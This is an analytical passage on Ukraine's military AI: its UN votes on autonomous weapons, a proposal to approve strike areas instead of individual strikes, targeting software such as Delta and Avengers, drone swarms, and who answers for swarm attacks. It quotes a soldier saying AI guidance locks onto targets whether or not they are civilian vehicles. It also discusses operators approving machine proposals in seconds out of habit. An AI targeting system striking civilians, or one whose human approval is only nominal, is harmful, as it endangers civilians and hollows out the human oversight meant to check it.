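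Ukraine was not necessarily being hypocritical, because a government can try a weapon, dislike the result and warn others about it, and the diplomats who drafted the submission may never have heard of the test. The warning about target identification is what one would expect from a country that had watched such software fail. One of the academics who spoke to New Scientist drew a similar lesson, that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. The academic's conclusion is a guess, since Ukraine might have stopped after one attempt for legal reasons or for fear of hitting its own troops.

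Ukraine's votes on the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons have been less consistent than its warnings. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) record the first two roll calls. The third result comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists only the states that voted against or abstained.

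| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Neither against nor abstaining |

Small Wars Journal's description of Ukraine as a supporter of resolutions on the human role in the use of force is therefore only partly right. Ukraine abstained some six months after the reported test, but there is little reason to connect the two. Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia or Ukraine, abstained on the same day, and all five had voted in favour the year before, as Ukraine had. A shared worry is a better explanation than a secret Ukrainian trial. The roll call doesn't include reasons, so the worry can only be guessed at. These countries may have been reluctant to encourage limits on weapons they might need against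 Russia, which voted against the resolution all three times.

Ukraine either voted for the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons or did not vote. It probably voted for it, because its delegation voted on other resolutions at the same meeting, including a lone abstention on one about outer space. The resolution called on members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names Ukraine as a co-sponsor of that year's separate resolution on military AI.

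*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, appears to be about the committee vote of late 2026. The total does not show how Ukraine voted.

At talks under the convention in Geneva in November 2026, states committed to developing rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which left open whether the rules would be binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the outcome is weak evidence of what Ukraine itself wanted. Until the members agree on rules, Ukraine's obligations in this area come from general humanitarian law, including Article 36.

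### Approving areas instead of strikes

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an August 2026 article on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war website at West Point, proposes letting states use weapons like those in the 2024 test, under conditions. Its author, Michael Carey, heads the American Society for AI. He argues that approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. In his view, an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is only signing off on the machine's judgment.

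Carey thinks the law should attach responsibility to decisions that a commander can still make carefully. The first is the choice of program, which sets the kinds of target a system may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may decide alone. Commanders of Aegis warships already work this way when they select a mode of defence instead of approving every interception. Carey admits that this isn't enough for attack drones. A single flight may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, each needing a different program, and a commander who has lost the link to the drone can't change the program during the flight.

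So he adds a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify each by risk and limit autonomy there for a stated period. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a system certified for the task could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly certified system could do so, and any other would need direct human control. The drone would store these limits and switch to its most restrictive mode when the period ended or it crossed a boundary. Each cell would have a named author and an expiry time, so investigators could later examine whether that person had classified it properly.

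Armies already use no-fire areas and zones where they may attack freely for a set time, so the idea is less radical than it sounds. It would also do much to meet measures C and J, because a senior officer could approve the map and the limits would still work without a communications link.

The main practical difficulty, which Carey concedes, is drawing the map correctly and keeping it correct as the battle moves. A family may return to a cell that was empty in the morning. He replies that staffs already gather the intelligence they would need, but accepts that certification will never guarantee safety. Commanders under pressure would also have a reason to mark doubtful ground as low-risk, because they would lose much of the advantage of autonomy if they drew the map cautiously.

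A legal objection is harder to answer. A map can show where civilians are likely to be, but not whether a soldier has just dropped his rifle. Mako maintains that humanitarian law requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precaution, and on a strict reading, a commander who approved an area hours earlier has not made that judgment about this soldier. Carey replies that these assessments depend largely on the surroundings, which is more persuasive for proportionality than for surrender. His scheme would be safer if commanders limited it to targets such as vehicles and artillery, although people may be inside or beside those too.

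Carey also exaggerates when he calls the human in the loop "effectively dead". He acknowledges that drones connected by cable keep their link to the pilot, and Ukraine's National Guard now relies mainly on these drones. When the pilot can still see the target, looking at it is much better than relying on a map.

The 2024 test, as Kokhanovskyy described it, resembles Carey's scheme without most of its safeguards. Somebody chose a mode and an area, but Kokhanovskyy mentioned no certified error rate, classification of the ground, time limit or named officer who had approved it.

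## Targeting software and drones that work in groups

In his Lieber Institute article, Carey criticizes operators who approve targets in seconds, and his criticism also applies to systems that keep a person in charge. Ukraine has too few analysts to watch all its drone video, so software selects what they review. It also has too few pilots, so some now run several drones at once. In both cases a person still makes the decision, but how meaningful that decision is depends on how much time and information the person has.

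### What the software does

The main system is Delta, the defence ministry's digital battlefield map. According to CSIS, Ukraine's intelligence sources send it tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, and it shows the enemy positions identified from this data on the phone or tablet of almost every unit commander. Other programs feed Delta or work alongside it. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes what the US data company Palantir contributes, and UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces* covers the newest system.

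| System | What it does | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Combines reports from many sources on a shared map | Defence ministry |
| VEZHA | Streams live drone video, puts the busiest streams first and lets several people log what they see | Defence ministry, as part of Delta |
| Avengers | Recognises military equipment in video and photographs | Defence ministry team that began as volunteers |
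| Zvook | Detects and classifies drones, missiles and aircraft by sound | Ukrainian developers, with the voice technology company Respeecher |
| Griselda | Extracts intelligence from chat messages and intercepted Russian communications | Ukrainian developers |
| Palantir's software | Combines satellite, drone and other surveillance data for analysis and planning | Palantir |
| SPECTR | Finds patterns in combat data and recommends plans to commanders | The ministry's A1 artificial intelligence centre |

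Avengers comes closest to a machine that proposes targets. It identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article about the Ukrainian front. People then validate the targets and decide which are worth the ammunition. In August 2026, the ministry said AI was saving analysts up to 90% of the time they spent searching photographs and video for signs of the enemy, RBC-Ukraine reported.

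Much of that saving comes from footage that nobody studies closely. VEZHA sensibly gives low priority to video of fairly empty fields, but an analyst who checks only what the software has marked will catch its false alarms but not what it missed. SPECTR's advice may be even harder to check. An analyst can look at a picture of a supposed tank, but has no picture to compare with a forecast of what a Russian brigade will do next. Several combat units were testing SPECTR in September 2026.

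Danylo Tsvok, who heads the A1 centre, told AP (2026) in April that "AI makes it possible to automate parts of the kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. He said Ukraine had to decide faster than Russia to survive, and that smart weapons could work together under one assessment platform within three to five years. He denied that the goal was "100% autonomy".

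In June he told Reuters, in an interview carried by AsiaOne, that he wanted a single system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command. He said AI might eventually work faster than the people who approve its proposals, and that their presence would then slow decisions down. His two interviews are consistent, but they show that human approval will come under more pressure as the automated steps get faster, because it will look like the source of delay.

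### Where the training data comes from

The Avengers team started in 2022 with footage from roadside cameras, which it used to track Russian columns. After the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the cameras captured much less useful footage, and the models trained on it lost much of their value. The team then turned to drone video, which varied far more in angle and quality. Volunteers and private companies labelled the video under common standards for attributes such as resolution and season, creating what CSIS calls a "universal military data set". Vetted developers can train their models on selected parts of the data set inside the ministry's protected environment.

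The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian engineers have used more than two million hours of drone footage for training. Ukraine also shares battlefield data with allied countries through the Brave1 Dataroom. After meeting Palantir's chief executive in May 2026, Fedorov, then defence minister, said that partners train their models on real data from a modern war and Ukraine gets new technology sooner in return. In July, RBC-Ukraine reported a deal under which Swarmer, a Ukrainian maker of software for groups of drones, would use Ukrainian drone experience to train AI for the United States.

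### One operator, several drones

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo delivery, the least risky use of drone groups. An operator marks an area on the map, software plots routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. A mistake usually means losing some supplies, so cargo flights are a good way to learn how many drones one person can manage.

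Some units now also attack with groups of drones. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that the unit Lasar's Group assigns five bomber drones to a single pilot to save manpower. Swarmer's software automates more of the attack. According to the company's account in Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a reconnaissance drone maps the routes and the bombers automatically coordinate when and in what order to attack, while people approve the strikes. The headline of Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, implies more autonomy than the company describes. According to the article, the usual group is three drones, with up to eight in some units and 25 in tests. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they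 overloaded their own network.

Sources disagree about how common this is. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that front-line crews had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software and needed three people instead of nine. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes today's "swarms" as one operator with several platforms and says nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Both could be right if Kupriienko's total includes missions in which the software only helped a crew plan or fly. His figures also leave out a drawback of the smaller crew, which has six fewer people to notice a mistake.

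Interceptors endanger people less because nobody is aboard the drones and missiles they attack. Interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial targets destroyed, according to UNITED24 Media. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian model, Octopus, can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that during a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

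That is a good argument under measure E, because the appropriate level of care depends on what a failure would do. A drone could still hit a friendly aircraft, and wreckage can fall on a town. Octopus is harder to reconcile with the ministry's own rule that people must verify targets. Perhaps operators don't use everything the drone is designed to do, or perhaps the ministry counts supervision as verification.

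### Bias and care

Measure D covers unintended bias, which in targeting software means errors that affect some people or objects more than others. The Avengers team's labelling standards help reduce this bias because they stop one volunteer's habits, or one season's footage, from skewing the models.

However, the hard cases CSIS mentions from the team's test set are all Russian tanks that have been repainted, camouflaged, hidden in a bush or covered with a net. Testing on them shows little about how often the software marks an ambulance, a farmer's van or a Ukrainian soldier as a target. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who spent time with Ukrainian drone units, describes Russian troops using civilian vehicles and clothes. If labellers correctly mark those vehicles as military, a model may learn to treat any car near the front as a target.

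Bondar described to Nover a case in which software classed a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Keeping a person in the decision limits the harm from such errors but does not correct the model. Zvook has a reported false-positive rate of 1.6%. No public figure gives a comparable rate for Avengers or shows what it mistakes for a target.

The evidence on measure E is mixed. The Cairo Review reports that Brave1, the state body that supports defence start-ups, assesses each project for compliance with Ukrainian and humanitarian law, and that the assessors include lawyers and ethicists. The article names no project that failed. But AI Frontiers reports that Ukraine changed its drone training so that crews treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. A National Guard soldier named Illia told its reporter that AI guidance "locks onto a target regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not".

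Additional Protocol I requires the opposite, that an attacker presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt. If the training changed as AI Frontiers describes, it moved away from measures B and E. But the article cites no order or manual, so it is unclear whether this was national policy or the practice of some units.

### Records that defence staff can audit

Measure F should be easiest for Ukraine to meet with software it builds itself. The ministry holds the Avengers data, wrote the labelling rules and controls the environment where outside developers train their models, so its staff could presumably trace a bad model back to its training footage.

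They may find this harder with commercial products. Companies also train models on footage from their own operations or from social media, which the ministry may never have seen. CSIS adds that manufacturers encrypt their drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it. The encryption will also prevent the ministry's auditors from inspecting the software unless the ministry has a way to access it. How much Ukraine can inspect Palantir's software depends on what the company agrees to show.

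Records of individual decisions matter as much as records of design. VEZHA's users log tanks, artillery strikes and other events with screenshots, so an investigator could often establish what they saw. There is no public information on whether Delta also stores what the software recommended, who approved the strike and how long that person took. Ukraine has not published an audit of any of these systems, though measure F requires only that its own defence personnel can audit them.

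### Six seconds for each decision

Measure G concerns training. The public figures on Ukrainian training cover how quickly soldiers learn to operate drones. There is no public syllabus for the analysts who check Avengers' proposals, and no public sign of a course on automation bias.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval means much. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He argued that everyone is happy when an operator rightly agrees with the AI, but that an operator who rightly disagrees ultimately changes nothing. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) makes a related argument that human oversight often satisfies the rule in name while automation bias, incentives and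 opaque software undermine it.

In an invented example, ten drones each propose one target a minute to a single operator, who has six seconds for each decision. If the software is right 95% of the time, 30 of the 600 proposals the operator receives in an hour will be wrong. Six seconds may be enough to confirm that the software has marked a vehicle, but not to work out who is using it or who is standing behind it. After several hundred correct proposals, the operator will probably approve the next one out of habit, so Hoskins is right about a case like this.

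A correct objection matters because the drone does not attack if the operator rejects the proposal. Approval is meaningless here because of the operator's workload, which the army sets. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle two proposals a minute, so handling ten a minute would take five operators. The army must then find four more people or let most of the proposals lapse. It also needs a firm rule that unreviewed proposals expire and never count as approved.

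Ukraine's average workload looks lighter than this. Avengers finds 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, and many people share the checking. The invented operator would get through that many in 20 hours. But the average doesn't reflect the hours of a major assault, when proposals arrive fastest and the people checking them are most tired.

The Cipher Brief proposes capping the number of priority alerts a person can receive, showing the software's reasons and confidence, and auditing how often people overrule it. The Cipher Brief would treat an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning. An article in Small Wars Journal adds that operators must be free to dismiss even a high-confidence recommendation. Ukraine may already do some of this, but no public source shows that it does.

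If the software is right 99% of the time, careful and careless operators will both approve about 99% of its proposals, so approval rates do little to distinguish them. A better test would be to slip known false targets into exercises and count how many each operator rejects. Avengers' collection of hard cases could supply some of these targets. Recording approvals, training operators and limiting their workload can therefore keep human approval meaningful, but this requires more people or means missing some targets. Hoskins expects a country facing an existential threat to "use whatever means possible". This is the more worrying part of his argument, because a limit on workload is easy to drop when the front is giving way.

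### Who answers for an attack by a group

The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), a legal analysis by Burak Oktenli, assumes that existing law covers groups of drones and that a commander who sends a group is as responsible as one who orders artillery fire. But responsibility depends on a foreseeable human decision, and Oktenli argues that long before the drones take off, designers settle where that decision is made. He distinguishes three patterns of control.

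**Every drone must agree.** The group attacks only if each member meets its own targeting threshold. Oktenli thinks small Ukrainian teams worked in roughly this way early in the war, and that explicit, recorded human confirmations made the chain of command easy to trace. It is easy to trace only if a person is behind each threshold. If ten drones run the same program, their agreement is not an independent check, because they may all make the same mistake.

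A large drone operation allows for losses and succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. Responsibility spreads across the whole group, because no single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful. The commander who ordered the operation is still responsible for it, but an investigator would struggle to connect that order to a particular death. Oktenli sees Ukraine moving in this direction.

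In some groups, one drone leads and the others follow, as analysts have described in Russian long-range strikes. The decision is easy to trace to the person who set the lead drone's parameters, but an enemy who deceives that drone misdirects every follower. The chain of command then depends on whether the person who set the parameters understood what the followers would do.

Using many drones at once does not by itself cause the problem. When Ukraine sent roughly 100 drones against Russian airbases in June 2025, each reportedly had its own pilot.

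Swarmer says its software combines the patterns, with one drone mapping the routes, the bomber drones coordinating the timing and a person approving the strike. An investigator can identify who approved the strike, but the approval covers the scene as it looked at that moment. If medics reach the wounded between the first bomb and the second, nobody has approved an attack on the people now at the site.

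Oktenli wants tamper-proof records of when sensors disagreed, how confident the system was and when each step occurred. But he warns that such records cannot show whether the system's information was true. An enemy could feed it slightly false data for weeks, and the logs would still look orderly. This is a serious risk for an army whose units share one map. He would therefore have the records also cover the integrity of the incoming data, which goes further than measure F.

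He would also include the pattern of control in the Article 36 legal review, so that the reviewer can identify before the first flight where human judgment enters in each mode. For drones that choose their own order of attack, the reviewer would have to determine how long an approval lasts and who can withdraw it between bombs.
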